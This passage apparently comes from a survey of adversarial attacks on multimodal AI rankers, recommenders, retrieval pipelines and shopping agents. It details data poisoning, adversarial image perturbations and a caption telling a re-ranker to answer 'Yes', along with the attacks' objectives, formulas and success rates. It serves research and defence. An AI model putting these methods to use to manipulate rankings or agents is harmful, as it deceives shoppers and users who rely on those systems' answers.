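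MGEO's combined gain of 2.25 places also equals 0.25 on this scale. Nimase and colleagues' results show that a gain of this size can depend heavily on the evaluation, even when the attacked texts stay the same. They did not test image attacks, so MGEO's gain might not fall as far.

### Rewriting without access to the ranker

Sellers can edit a listing with commercial generative tools, without using gradients, but in MGEO's comparison this raised products by an average of only 0.30 places. GPT-4o-mini wrote an addition to the description and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini edited the photograph. The text was fluent and the pictures were attractive, but the edits worsened the rankings of keyboards and non-stick pans. Du and colleagues conclude that better-looking content is not enough and that an attack must target the ranker's criteria.

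The results of Nimase and colleagues suggest the opposite. They assumed that most attackers do not know the platform's ranking prompt, and used Llama-3.1-8B as the main ranker. The table shows some of their average gains, converted into places in a list of ten.

| Text attack | Access to the ranker | Gain in places |
|---|---|---|
| StealthRank | weights | 0.3 |
| One added passage by GPT-4o-mini | none | 0.4 |
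| Full rewrite by GPT-4o-mini | none | 1.1 |
| Repeated search with ranker feedback | queries only | 1.6 |

The added passage is close to what Du and colleagues tried, and it produced a similarly small gain. Rewriting the whole description worked nearly three times as well, even though the rewriting model received no information about the ranker. MGEO's commercial baseline therefore probably understates what a seller could achieve with ordinary tools.

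The optimised text was also easier to detect. Nimase and colleagues used another language model to flag manipulated descriptions, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions. The model flagged every StealthRank text but only 31% of the full rewrites.

Sellers can also improve photographs by trial and error. In *Visual Persuasion* (2026), models judge a product photograph and suggest changes to its composition, lighting or background. An image generator makes the changes, and the process repeats. These edits can look like normal product photography, unlike MGEO's pixel patterns. The study examines what influences a VLM's choices, including those of shopping agents, so its results do not directly measure movement in a ranked list of ten.

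### C3H: editing a listing without querying the system

*C3H* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller with much less access than MGEO assumes. This seller has no gradients and never queries the target system. The attack only deletes or reorders words in the seller's own listing, and crops the photograph or adjusts its lighting.

The main target was VIP5, a recommender that uses a person's past choices and product text and images to predict what that person will want next. VIP5 scored 99 candidates one at a time, with the seller's item already among them. C3H is therefore also a frozen-list test, but it has the model score each candidate separately instead of putting them all in one prompt.

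VIP5 compresses each image into a few tokens, which loses detail. Guan and colleagues reasoned that a feature has the most influence if it survives this compression and appears in both the text and the picture. For a running shoe, that might be a red sole that the title mentions and the photograph clearly shows. C3H uses public CLIP models to estimate both properties for each phrase f in the listing:

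$$\kappa(f) = 1 - \big(1-C(f)\big)\big(1-V(f)\big), \qquad \chi(f) = A_{\text{text}}(f)\cdot A_{\text{vis}}(f)$$

C measures how central the phrase is to the text, and V measures how much attention CLIP gives to the matching parts of the picture. The survival score κ is high if either C or V is high. For example, if C is 0.5 and V is 0.4, κ is 0.7. The agreement score χ is high only if the phrase is prominent in the text (A<sub>text</sub>) and also matches the picture (A<sub>vis</sub>). C3H ranks the phrases on both scores, moves the best one to the front of the text and chooses the image edit that supports it most.

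Guan and colleagues measured the exposure rate, the share of users who would find the item in their top 20. On MicroLens, a collection of short videos, C3H raised the rate from zero to 27.3%. The best of fifteen other attacks reached 19.7% with the same prompt.

The starting value of zero makes the effect look larger than it is, because Guan and colleagues chose only items that the unaltered recommender did not already rank highly. An item placed at random among 99 would enter the top 20 for about 20% of users. All fifteen other attacks reached 15% to 20% on MicroLens, and a version of C3H that picked its phrase at random reached 17.3%. Choosing the right phrase therefore added about ten percentage points.

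C3H did less well on other measures. It put the MicroLens items in the top ten for at most 7.8% of users, below the 10% expected from random placement. On Amazon beauty products, its top-20 rate was 2.9% or 6.2%, depending on the prompt, but still about twice that of the next-best attack. The tests used only nine target items on MicroLens, 14 beauty products and six sports products.

Guan and colleagues also gave the same edited listings to Qwen2-VL-2B, a small general VLM. C3H beat the other attacks in four of six tests and put the promoted product in the top 20 for 5% to 19% of users. Three filters designed to catch unusual content changed the exposure rate on MicroLens by less than 0.4 percentage points, because the edits resemble the ordinary changes that sellers make.

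### VENOMREC: poisoning the recommender's training data

An attacker can also change the recommender itself. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker controls 0.1% of user accounts, about 39 of the 39,387 in its Amazon clothing dataset, instead of a product listing. These accounts contribute altered reviews and images and add the target product to their histories. The operator then fine-tunes the recommender on this material along with everyone else's, so the attack changes how the model ranks items for all users rather than editing one item in a fixed list.

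The attack first finds popular products in the target's category, for example from a public best-seller list, and averages their embeddings. It then edits the target's text and image features in turn to move them towards this average. In each round, it concentrates on the words and image regions that receive the most attention in public models. A real attacker would also need to produce pictures with the required features.

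After fine-tuning, the target clothing item appeared in the top 20 for 71.7% of ordinary users, compared with 13.3% for the best other attack. It reached the top five for only 11.6%. A larger attack, using 0.7% of accounts, raised the top-five rate to 85%.

VENOMREC also provides a clearer test than MGEO of whether coordinating text and images helps. Guan and colleagues added the parts of the attack one at a time and measured the top-20 rate for clothing:

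| Parts of the attack | Users with the target in their top 20 |
|---|---|
| Altered user histories | 26.7% |
| Histories and images | 41.7% |
| Histories, images and text, edited independently | 56.2% |
| Histories, images and text, edited together | 71.7% |

The last two rows alter the same kinds of data, so the 15.5-percentage-point difference between them is a direct estimate of what coordination adds. MGEO has no such comparison because Du and colleagues did not combine a separately prepared text with a separately prepared image.

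This advantage varied across models and products. With a larger version of VIP5 and a collection of toys, VENOMREC put the target in the top 20 for 96% of users, but inserting the target at random points in the compromised histories did so for 95%. Promoting several products at once also weakened the attack. With five targets in the clothing collection, the average top-20 rate fell from 71.7% to 13.0%, partly because the targets competed for the same places.

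## Poisoning a pipeline of retriever, re-ranker and answering model

The attacks on product rankings started with the item already on the list, and those on page images stopped before re-ranking. In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested poisoned items on a full pipeline, where each item had to get past a retriever and a VLM re-ranker before it could change an answer. By repeating the attacks without the re-ranker, they found that re-ranking helped an attacker who had no access to any of the models but hindered one who had tuned an image to the retriever.

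### The pipeline and its questions

Each item in the collection is an image-caption pair. CLIP compares the embedding of the user's question with those of the images, ignoring the captions. The five nearest pairs go to a pointwise re-ranker, which scores each one by the probability that the VLM outputs "Yes" when asked whether the image is relevant to the question. The highest-scoring pairs go to the answering model.

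The questions come from two benchmarks, MultimodalQA and WebQA. The answering model receives one pair for each MultimodalQA question, which needs one image, and two pairs for each WebQA question, which often needs two images. Ha and colleagues kept only questions that the VLMs LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat both got wrong without retrieval, which left 125 from MultimodalQA and 1,261 from WebQA. In the main tests, one of these two VLMs did both the re-ranking and the answering.

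Every attack ran in three set-ups. The first had no re-ranking, and CLIP's top one or two pairs went straight to the answering model. In the second, the re-ranker received only the candidates' images, and in the third, it received their images and captions.

### False content for one question

In the local attack, the attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then adds one image-caption pair that supports the wrong answer. One question asked how many characters appear in a certain painting. The right answer was three, but the false pair showed a painting with the same title and five characters. A language model wrote the caption and an image generator drew a matching picture, which took about nine seconds. The attacker needs no access to the retriever, re-ranker or answering model, but has to know the question.

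A stronger version assumes white-box access to the retriever. It starts from the same false pair, keeps the caption unchanged, and uses gradient steps to move the image's embedding closer to the question's.

The table shows how often the poisoned pair reached the answering model on MultimodalQA.

| Attacker's access | Re-ranker | No re-ranking | Images only | Images and captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
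| None | LLaVA | 36.0% | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| None | Qwen-VL-Chat | 36.0% | 49.6% | 68.8% |
| Retriever | LLaVA | 88.8% | 60.8% | 74.4% |
| Retriever | Qwen-VL-Chat | 88.8% | 52.0% | 75.2% |

### Why re-ranking helped the weaker attacker

A poisoned pair has to come first in CLIP's ranking if there is no re-ranker, but only in the top five if there is one, because the re-ranker may then move it up. CLIP ranked the black-box pair first for only 36.0% of questions, but the re-ranker, Qwen-VL-Chat, selected it for 68.8%. CLIP must therefore have placed the pair in the top five for at least 68.8% of questions, and the re-ranker must have moved it up to first place for at least 32.8%.

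Much of the rise comes from the captions. CLIP does not use them in this pipeline, so the re-ranker is the first model to process the attacker's text. It is prompted to judge relevance, and a false caption written to answer the question can seem at least as relevant as a true one. The quality of the false content also matters. When Mistral-7B, a weaker language model, wrote the captions used to generate the images, re-ranking with LLaVA raised the selection rate only from 25.6% to 29.6%.

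The pixel changes in the stronger attack target CLIP's embedding, and there is no reason for them to raise another model's probability of "Yes". The re-ranker's input is therefore much like that in the black-box attack, with the same caption and an image that looks almost the same. The optimised pair already came first for 88.8% of questions before re-ranking, so re-ranking could hardly raise it but could easily move it down. When LLaVA re-ranked with captions, true pairs reached the answering model for 23.2% of questions instead of 8.8%.

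A transfer test supports this explanation. Ha and colleagues took images optimised for CLIP and used them against a related retriever, OpenCLIP. The poisoned pair came first for only 52.8% of questions, and re-ranking with LLaVA on images and captions raised this to 68.8%. Re-ranking helped the attacker again once the optimisation had lost part of its effect on the retriever.

A poor re-ranker could also produce such results, and LLaVA was not a good one. Before any attack, CLIP alone ranked the correct pair first for 83.2% of questions. Re-ranking with LLaVA lowered this to 66.4% on images alone and 81.6% with captions. Qwen-VL-Chat with captions raised it to 88.0%, yet this set-up also selected the black-box pair most often. A re-ranker can therefore be better at finding relevant items and still be more likely to select false ones.

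The re-ranker caught some crude fakes. In a control test, Ha and colleagues attached the false captions to copies of the original images. With captions included, LLaVA selected the true pair for 58.4% of questions and the falsely captioned copy for 28.0%. The main attack avoids this mismatch between image and caption by generating a new image to fit the false caption.

### Effect on the answers

Re-ranking also made access to the retriever much less useful to the attacker. With LLaVA and no re-ranking, the system gave the attacker's exact answer to 56.8% of MultimodalQA questions when the attacker had retriever access and 22.4% when the attacker didn't. After re-ranking on images and captions, the figures were 48.8% and 40.0%. With Qwen-VL-Chat they were 49.6% and 46.4%, so an attacker with an ordinary image generator did almost as well as one with the retriever's weights.

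The local attack did less damage on WebQA, where the answering model's prompt could still include a true pair in second place. With LLaVA re-ranking on images and captions, correct answers fell from 26.4% to 20.8% under the black-box attack and to 17.3% with retriever access. Retriever access raised the poisoned pair's selection rate from 68.3% to 95.9%, but the attacker's answer score rose only from 20.2% to 22.8%. The scoring gives credit for overlapping key words, so part of the attacker's score may come from similarities between the right and wrong answers.

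### Filling a list of five

The global attack is meant to spoil the answer to every question. It turns random noise into a hub image for all the benchmark's questions. One version needs white-box access only to the retriever and adds five poisoned pairs. Their caption describes the pair as always relevant and includes an instruction for the re-ranker to answer "Yes". Five other captions that only asserted relevance worked about as well.

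CLIP passes only five candidates to the re-ranker, so five successful hubs fill the list and exclude the true pair. With LLaVA and captions, the true pair reached the answering model for 81.6% of MultimodalQA questions before the attack and 1.6% after it. The figure after the attack was also 1.6% without re-ranking, so re-ranking did not help. A longer candidate list would have left room for true pairs, but Ha and colleagues did not test one.

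The paper is inconsistent about how many items the attack adds in the two global settings. Its general description gives one item, but its list of settings gives five pairs for an attacker with access to only the retriever and one pair for an attacker with access to all three stages. The WebQA results for retriever-only access fit five pairs, because the attack kept every true pair out of both places in the prompt, which a single item could not have done.

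### One image against all three stages

The other version of the global attack adds one pair and assumes white-box access to the retriever, re-ranker and answering model. It adjusts the image x to raise three quantities together:

$$J = \lambda_1 J_{\text{ret}} + \lambda_2 J_{\text{rank}} + (1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\, J_{\text{ans}}$$

$$J_{\text{ret}} = \sum_{q}\cos\big(f_I(x), f_T(q)\big), \qquad J_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{q}\log P(\text{Yes} \mid q, x, t)$$

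$$J_{\text{ans}} = \sum_{q}\log P(\text{sorry} \mid q, x, t, Z_q)$$

The sums run over all the questions q. The encoders f<sub>I</sub> and f<sub>T</sub> belong to the retriever, t is the fixed caption, and Z<sub>q</sub> is the other material in the answering model's prompt. J<sub>ret</sub> is high when the image is close to the questions, J<sub>rank</sub> when the re-ranker is likely to answer "Yes", and J<sub>ans</sub> when the answering model is likely to reply "sorry". The weights λ balance the three stages, and in several experiments they were 0.2 for retrieval, 0.3 for re-ranking and 0.5 for answering.

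The table shows the share of MultimodalQA questions answered correctly. Where there was re-ranking, it used images and captions.

| Re-ranker / answering model | Attack | No re-ranking | With re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA / LLaVA | none | 59.2% | 56.8% |
| LLaVA / LLaVA | five pairs, retriever access | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| LLaVA / LLaVA | one pair, full access | 9.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen / Qwen | none | 56.0% | 55.2% |
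| Qwen / Qwen | five pairs, retriever access | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen / Qwen | one pair, full access | 1.6% | 12.8% |
| LLaVA / Qwen | none | – | 51.2% |
| LLaVA / Qwen | five pairs, retriever access | – | 8.8% |
| LLaVA / Qwen | one pair, full access | – | 46.4% |

Re-ranking restored some correct answers, even though the single image was designed to mislead the re-ranker. The attack largely failed when LLaVA re-ranked and Qwen-VL-Chat answered. Ha and colleagues had prepared an image for that combination, so poor transfer alone does not explain the failure. They suggest that the differences between the two models made a single image harder to optimise. This supports using separate models for re-ranking and answering, although that setup gave no protection against the five pairs that filled the list.

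The attack's effect after re-ranking also depended on the weights. Ha and colleagues tried 14 weight settings with Qwen-VL-Chat. With image-only re-ranking, the true pair still reached the answering model for 0.8% to 30.4% of questions, depending on the setting. The researchers concluded that the choice mattered little, but they based this on averages from the set-up without re-ranking.

On WebQA, with Qwen-VL-Chat and captions, one poisoned image cut correct answers from 22.7% to zero, although 52.9% of the true pairs still reached the answering model. The five poisoned pairs displaced all the true evidence but left 15.0% of answers correct. Ha and colleagues' claim that several poisoned items did more harm than access to the whole pipeline holds for the LLaVA results on MultimodalQA, but not for the answers on WebQA.

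### Small collections and older models

These experiments used collections of a few hundred pairs for MultimodalQA and about two thousand for WebQA, so a false pair had far fewer competitors than it would in a web-scale index. The number of questions was also small. The increase from 36.0% to 55.2% in the black-box attack represents 24 more questions out of 125. However, the same pattern appeared with both re-rankers and with false pictures from another image generator, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

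LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat are also old by 2026 standards, and Ha and colleagues used them as general models with a yes-or-no prompt. A re-ranker trained for the task might separate true and false pairs better. However, the local attack was not designed to raise the re-ranker's score, and this adaptation helped the text-only attack in *SilentRetrieval*.

The latest version of *MM-PoisonRAG* tests several defences. Rewording the question before retrieval barely changed the results. A filter that checks whether image and caption match, set to wrongly flag 5% of honest pairs, caught none of the poisoned ones. This is unsurprising for the local attack, because its images were made to match their captions. A detector for odd text or disturbed pixels, with the same false-alarm rate, caught 10.4% of the black-box pairs and at most 4.0% of the global ones.

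Other studies suggest that a large collection alone does not prevent such attacks. *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added five false pairs for each target question to a collection of 481,782. Each question combined an image with text. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the answering model, the attack succeeded up to 98% of the time. Five pairs would again be enough to fill a candidate list of five, though this pipeline had no re-ranker.

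An attacker who does not know the questions can instead spread poisoned items across the collection. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) grouped medical images into 40 clusters and altered one image per cluster to move it towards the cluster's centre, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The poisoned items made up less than 1% of the collection. The attached reports contained subtle errors, because the answering model might correct obvious ones. With CLIP as the retriever and GPT-4o answering, accuracy on true-or-false questions about one set of chest X-rays fell from an average of 89.6% without poisoning to 77.9% with it. On a second set, it fell only from 37.8% to 36.8%. This system also had no re-ranker.

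### Editing only the image

An attacker may not control the captions, since many systems generate their own. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a real image that answers a question and changes the detail the answer depends on, such as the number of toes on a rooster. One model plans the change, another edits the image, and the planning model checks that the result supports the wrong answer. The attacker needs no access to the target system.

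The altered image still shows the right subject, so better retrievers tend to return it more often. In a collection of 30,000 photographs from COCO, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B ranked it first for 84.1% of questions, compared with 66.8% for a small version of CLIP. With 1,000 photographs, the rates were 94.6% and 88.7%. The other photographs were general, so the altered image may have had few relevant images to outrank.

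The whole attack succeeded for 40% to 65% of questions, depending on the retrieval method, the collection and the answering model. The answering models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer VLMs are also vulnerable. Colour changes were the most effective, while changes to layout or the number of objects worked less often. When a model received the altered image, it gave the attacker's answer to 62.4% of the questions it had answered correctly without any image.

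Liang and colleagues used no re-ranker and passed only the top-ranked image to the answering model. Passing three images reduced the attack's success at the answering stage from 70.6% to 63.1%. A re-ranker that checks only relevance would probably keep the poisoned image, since it is relevant to the question despite one false detail.

### Poisoning the metadata

Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, do the reverse. They leave the image alone and change its caption, tags or description. This suits a site where staff control the photographs but users can edit the text. Their attack, MM-MEPA, assumes a retriever that scores an item on both parts:

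$$\text{score}(q,I,t) = \alpha\, \langle e_q, e_I\rangle + (1-\alpha)\,\langle e_q, e_t\rangle$$

Here e<sub>q</sub>, e<sub>I</sub> and e<sub>t</sub> are the embeddings of the question, image and text, and the angle brackets denote similarity. The weight α sets how much the image counts. The attack generates many false captions, discards those whose similarity to the image falls below a threshold, and keeps the one closest to the question.

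False captions alone had almost no effect in Ha and colleagues' tests, where the retriever compared questions only with images, but they can succeed when the retrieval score includes the text. With CLIP on MultimodalQA, the poisoned item ranked first for 40.4% of questions, and LLaVA's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 41.3%. The effect was larger on WebQA, where the poisoned item ranked in the top two for 89.1% of questions and accuracy fell from 38.3% to 7.9%.

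The highest reported success rate, 91.6%, is for the retriever SigLIP on MultimodalQA, where it found the correct image for only 15.2% of questions before the attack. The measure of success is also loose, because it counts any answer whose words appear in the false caption. With CLIP and BLIP-2, the reported success rate is 50.0%, although the answering model received the poisoned item for only 40.4% of questions. Some of the counted answers may therefore share words with the caption by chance.

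Rewording the questions made little difference, and the false captions matched their images about as well as the true ones. The pipeline had no re-ranker. In Ha and colleagues' control test, LLaVA chose the true caption about twice as often as a false one for the same image, which suggests re-ranking on images and captions might help. But MM-MEPA chooses its captions to fit the image, so they could be harder to reject.

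### Altering the question instead of the collection

*HV-Attack* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) alters the image that a user submits with a question, rather than poisoning the collection. It works within a budget of 8/255 and needs white-box access to the retriever. The attack first moves the image away from its own caption and towards the caption of a very different image. It then moves the combined image and question towards an unrelated passage. The top five results go to the answering model without re-ranking.

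On a benchmark with about 169,000 text passages, a version of CLIP trained for the task ranked a passage containing the answer among its top five results for 74.6% of questions. The attack reduced this to 31.8%. LLaVA's answer score fell much less, from 63.3 to 54.2.

The full attack has limited practical use because it gives the retriever and the answering model different altered copies of the image, whereas a user normally uploads a single image. The retrieval results do not depend on using two copies. The share of questions with a useful passage in the top ten fell from 83.3% to 44.2%, so a re-ranker given those ten passages would have had no useful passage to choose for more than half of the questions.

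## Steering an agent that chooses from a page of products

In the pipelines that Ha and colleagues attacked, one operator ran the retriever, the re-ranker and the answering model. When someone asks a shopping agent to buy a T-shirt, different companies usually run retrieval and re-ranking. The shop's search engine makes the candidate list and displays it as a results page. The agent, a VLM that operates a web browser, then acts as a re-ranker with a cut-off of one by processing a screenshot of that page and clicking on one product.

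The agent receives the whole page as a single picture, and an attacking seller's photograph takes up only a small part of it. Unlike an ordinary re-ranker, the agent can scroll or apply a filter to get more candidates. The seller does not know which agent a shopper uses, and the shop that accepts the photograph has no control over the agent.

In the studies below, researchers gave the attacked product directly to the model, so these are frozen-list tests, which skip the retrieval step. An altered photograph could keep a product off the page if the shop's search compares image embeddings, but not if it searches only by text.

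### One photograph among five

In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) studied a seller who can alter only one product photograph, by at most 8/255 per pixel. Their attack, PRAC, assumes white-box access to the agent's model or to the open model behind it. The seller knows the general layout of the shop's pages but not where the product will appear or which products will be beside it. By contrast, MGEO, the attack on a list of ten products, kept the other nine fixed.

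The test used a mock shop that displayed five fashion products in a row. Each photograph covered 6.7% of the page. The listings gave names, categories and sizes but no prices, and every product fitted the request, so no choice was plainly wrong. The agent had already opened the shop and searched for the product, and its prompt still included the screenshots and actions from those steps.

Seip and Hein altered 40 photographs. For each prompt format, they tested every photograph on 25 pages, five for each position, with competing products they had not used to prepare the attack.

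### Drawing attention instead of forcing a reply

The most direct attack would raise the probability of one fixed reply. This is difficult against an agent that replies with a click, because the correct coordinates depend on where the product appears on the page. An image prepared to produce a click on the fourth position would fail if the product appeared second.

PRAC targets the model's attention instead, the mechanism that LAMP also exploited. It maximises the attacked photograph's share of the attention from the answer to the page:

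$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|\,|S|}\sum_{t \in T}\ \sum_{(h,l) \in S}\log\frac{\Psi^{h,l}(t,P)}{\Psi^{h,l}(t,V)}\right]$$

x′ is the altered photograph, T contains tokens of the answer, and S contains attention heads h in layers l. P is the set of visual tokens that cover the photograph, and V is the set that covers the whole page. Ψ adds up the attention from token t to the tokens in either set. The expectation averages over positions and competing products.

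The logarithm makes the attack spread its effect over many heads. Raising the photograph's share of attention in one head from 1% to 2% improves the objective as much as raising it in another from 30% to 60%. PRAC also ignores both heads that attend little to the page and answer tokens that depend little on it.

To make the pattern work in any position, Seip and Hein first ran 500 steps with the photograph in one place. They then ran 2,500 more, averaging the gradients over all five positions and replacing one competing product every 50 steps. They also tested a version of Chameleon, an earlier attack that changes the position and every competitor at each step. This version averaged only 31.1%, which they attribute to the lack of a consistent direction between steps.

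Measurements of attention support the intended mechanism. The altered photograph's share of the attention to the page rose from 6.4% to 21.2% on average. Even without an attack, the models tended to choose products that received more attention. The chosen product's average attention rank was between 1.43 and 2.19, depending on the model, compared with 3 if choices were unrelated to attention. Under PRAC, it was between 1.03 and 1.30.

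For comparison, Seip and Hein built a direct attack that raised the probability of a sentence recommending the product. That sentence does not depend on the product's position, and they trained the attack across positions and competitors in the same way as PRAC. Its average success rate was 61.1%, compared with 83.7% for PRAC. The gap was widest for Qwen3-VL when the prompt asked for a click without reasoning, with success rates of 32.5% for the direct attack and 80.8% for PRAC. In that format the model never writes the target sentence, but it still has to use the page's content to choose where to click.

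### Results by model

Without an attack, the agents chose the target product 20.7% of the time, close to the one in five expected by chance. The table shows how often they chose it under PRAC. The last column comes from a separate test on a booking site with eight listings.

| Model | Reasoning and click, prompt used in preparation | Reasoning and click, other prompts | Click only | Eight-item booking test |
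|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.3% | 94.4% | 80.8% | 89.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 82.5% | 78.8% | 78.1% | 25.5% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 97.7% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 54.1% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 75.4% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 33.0% |

With click-only prompts, Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL almost always chose the first product on the page. Because the target appeared equally often in each position, this bias produced the same 20% baseline as random choice would. PRAC largely overcame the bias, but a visible label on the photograph reading "Choose this product" did not, and Kimi-VL with click-only prompts still chose the labelled product only 20% of the time.

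The EvoCUA results are less certain because Seip and Hein excluded the many runs in which this model scrolled for more products instead of choosing one. In the setting with the most exclusions, they excluded 38% of the runs without an attack and 30% of those with one. If every excluded run had counted against the attack, almost no difference would remain between the two groups. Under the same assumption, PRAC would still lead by at least 27 percentage points in EvoCUA's other two settings.

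A larger model gave some protection. PRAC succeeded at least 93% of the time against the 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3-VL, and 72% to 80% of the time against the 32B version. Seip and Hein used the same number of steps for every size and expect that more steps would eliminate the difference.

The booking test was harder for the attacker. The agent chose among eight London listings with prices, ratings and room types, each covering 4.9% of the page. With PRAC, it chose the target listing 50.5% of the time on average, compared with 11.2% without an attack and about 31% with the direct attack. Qwen3-VL remained almost as vulnerable as in the shop, while PRAC's success rate against GLM-4.6V fell by more than 50 percentage points. The extra information on the page may explain part of that fall, but the experiment did not isolate its effect and covered only ten target listings.

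### How far PRAC travels

Many companies build agents by fine-tuning open models, so Seip and Hein tested PRAC on four fine-tuned versions without using their weights. The attack's success rate stayed within 2.6 percentage points of the original for two versions of Qwen3-VL and one of GLM-4.6V. For Cosmos-Reason2, Nvidia's version of Qwen3-VL, it fell to 57.8% with reasoning and 35.0% without. Fine-tuning can weaken the attack but doesn't reliably do so.

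A seller who doesn't know which model a shopper's agent uses can prepare one photograph to target several. A photograph prepared jointly for Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL succeeded 5 to 24 percentage points less often than photographs prepared for each model separately. It barely affected two small commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the product about 25% of the time, compared with 21% to 24% without the attack, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it slightly less often than without the attack.

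Saving the altered photographs as JPEGs at quality 75 also weakened the attack, reducing success to between 19% and 28%, close to the baseline. When Seip and Hein allowed for this compression when preparing the photographs, success recovered to an average of 41.3%. A shop could therefore stop unprepared attackers by recompressing uploads, but would only hinder those who expected it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) later tested a stronger form of image cleaning on the same five-product page.

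### Changing what a commercial model recognises

To attack commercial models, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used several public CLIP image encoders as substitutes. They altered a source photograph x so that its embeddings moved towards those of a chosen target image y:

$$\max_{x'}\ \sum_{f \in E}\cos\big(f(x'), f(y)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

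E is the set of encoders, and ε was usually 8/255. The method is standard projected gradient descent, with random changes to the image during preparation. The goal is to make the model recognise the wrong object and then answer sensibly about it.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with a $50 watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock. Six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, recommended the G-Shock at first. All six recommended the cheaper watch after the researchers altered its photograph to bring its embedding closer to that of a $10,000 Rolex.

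In another demonstration, closer to a shopping agent's task, Zhang and colleagues took a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch" and replaced one product photo with a picture of a candy watch, altered so that it resembled an Apple Watch to the encoders. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than its competitors. The demonstration used one saved page rather than a live listing.

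They also sabotaged a product, using a perturbation budget of only 4/255. After they perturbed an Apple Watch's photograph towards a candy watch, most of the six models switched to a cheaper Samsung. A real seller would need to control a rival's photograph to do this, which marketplaces normally prevent.

These product cases are demonstrations with a few chosen images, so they show that the attack can work but not how often. The study measured success rates only for other goals. For example, Zhang and colleagues altered 90 portraits so that models would mistake one public figure for another. Four models named the intended person in 22% to 54% of cases, but failed to name the real one in 84% to 96%. Hiding an identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one, and promoting a cheap watch as a Rolex requires replacing it.

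The model's answer can also reveal the attack. When Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes that Zhang and colleagues had altered to resemble Nike Air Jordans, its answer named Air Jordans. An attentive shopper might notice the mismatch, but would not get this clue from an agent that buys without explaining its choice.

### Changing the photograph and the text together

*Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measures the attack's success over 100 rounds per setting. Each round displayed eight films or eight shop products, so random choice would select the target 12.5% of the time. The attacker can edit one listing's picture and description and can see the users' requests and the agent's choices, but has no access to the agent's weights.

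The attack, CPS, works in rounds. In each round, GPT-4.1 rewrites the description and proposes one phrase to associate with the picture, such as "best film", and one to dissociate from it, such as "skip this". The attacker then changes the pixels to move the picture's embedding towards the first phrase and away from the second, using 19 CLIP models and many random crops so that the pattern survives resizing. The agent's next choice guides the next round.

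| Model | Films, text only | Films, text and image | Shopping, text only | Shopping, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53% | 56% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 26% | 32% | 33% | 41% |
| Pixtral Large | 38% | 40% | 17% | 21% |

Most of the effect came from the text, although Jiang and colleagues emphasise the power of combining text and image changes. Adding the image changes raised success by an average of 3.5 percentage points. The combined attack never did worse than text alone, so the image changes probably helped a little, although a gain of four points is only four rounds in a hundred. The agent's design may have favoured text, because a separate program extracted the words from the page and supplied them alongside the screenshot.

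Text alone can also steer agents towards more expensive products. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a merchant's description included claims about a product's availability or lineage but no instructions to the agent. One commercial model chose the promoted, more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials.

CPS is better than simpler text attacks partly because it is harder to detect. In the shopping test against GPT-4.1, a description that called the product the best reached 70%, almost as high as CPS. But when Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that one of the eight items was manipulated and asked which, it identified the item with that description 98% of the time and the CPS listing 26%.

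A separate test changed only the picture. The attacker guessed a popular search term, such as "marble table", and moved the photograph's embedding towards it. GPT-4.1 then chose the target 18.8% of the time, up from 11.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL chose it 25.3% of the time, up from 6.5%. These are the most useful figures to compare with PRAC, because the attacker changed no text and Jiang and colleagues counted the agents' choices.

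### Overriding an instruction to buy the cheapest

In PRAC's shop any product would do. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, instead asked agents to buy the cheaper of two items and tried to make them choose the expensive one. Their attack, PriceBlind, minimises two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda L_{\text{dec}}, \qquad L_{\text{dec}} = 1 - \cos(e', c) + \beta\cos(e', e)$$

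The first loss is low when the model is likely to output a click on the expensive item. In the second, e and e′ are the item's embeddings before and after the change, and c is the average embedding of 500 cheap products. This loss moves the photograph's embedding away from the original and towards those of cheap products, so the picture no longer matches the high price beside it. The full method sums this loss over two open models.

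Across 200 simulated shopping pages, PriceBlind succeeded 82% and 79% of the time against two open agents, compared with 4% without an attack. With only one of its two losses, it succeeded at most 45% of the time against the first agent. Images prepared on the open models also worked against GPT-4o (41%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (39%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (35%), compared with 2% without an attack. All three commercial models are old by 2026 standards.

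These results depend on stronger assumptions than PRAC's. The attacker knows the screenshot, or at least where the expensive item will appear on it, so they can aim for exact click coordinates. Each page has only one competing item. The commercial models gave coordinates in a single reply and did not browse a shop.

The explicit price rule also lets the operator check the agent's choice. A separate price check before the click cut PriceBlind's success rate from 82% to 12%. No comparable check exists when a shopper asks only for a good T-shirt.

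### Why the black-box results differ

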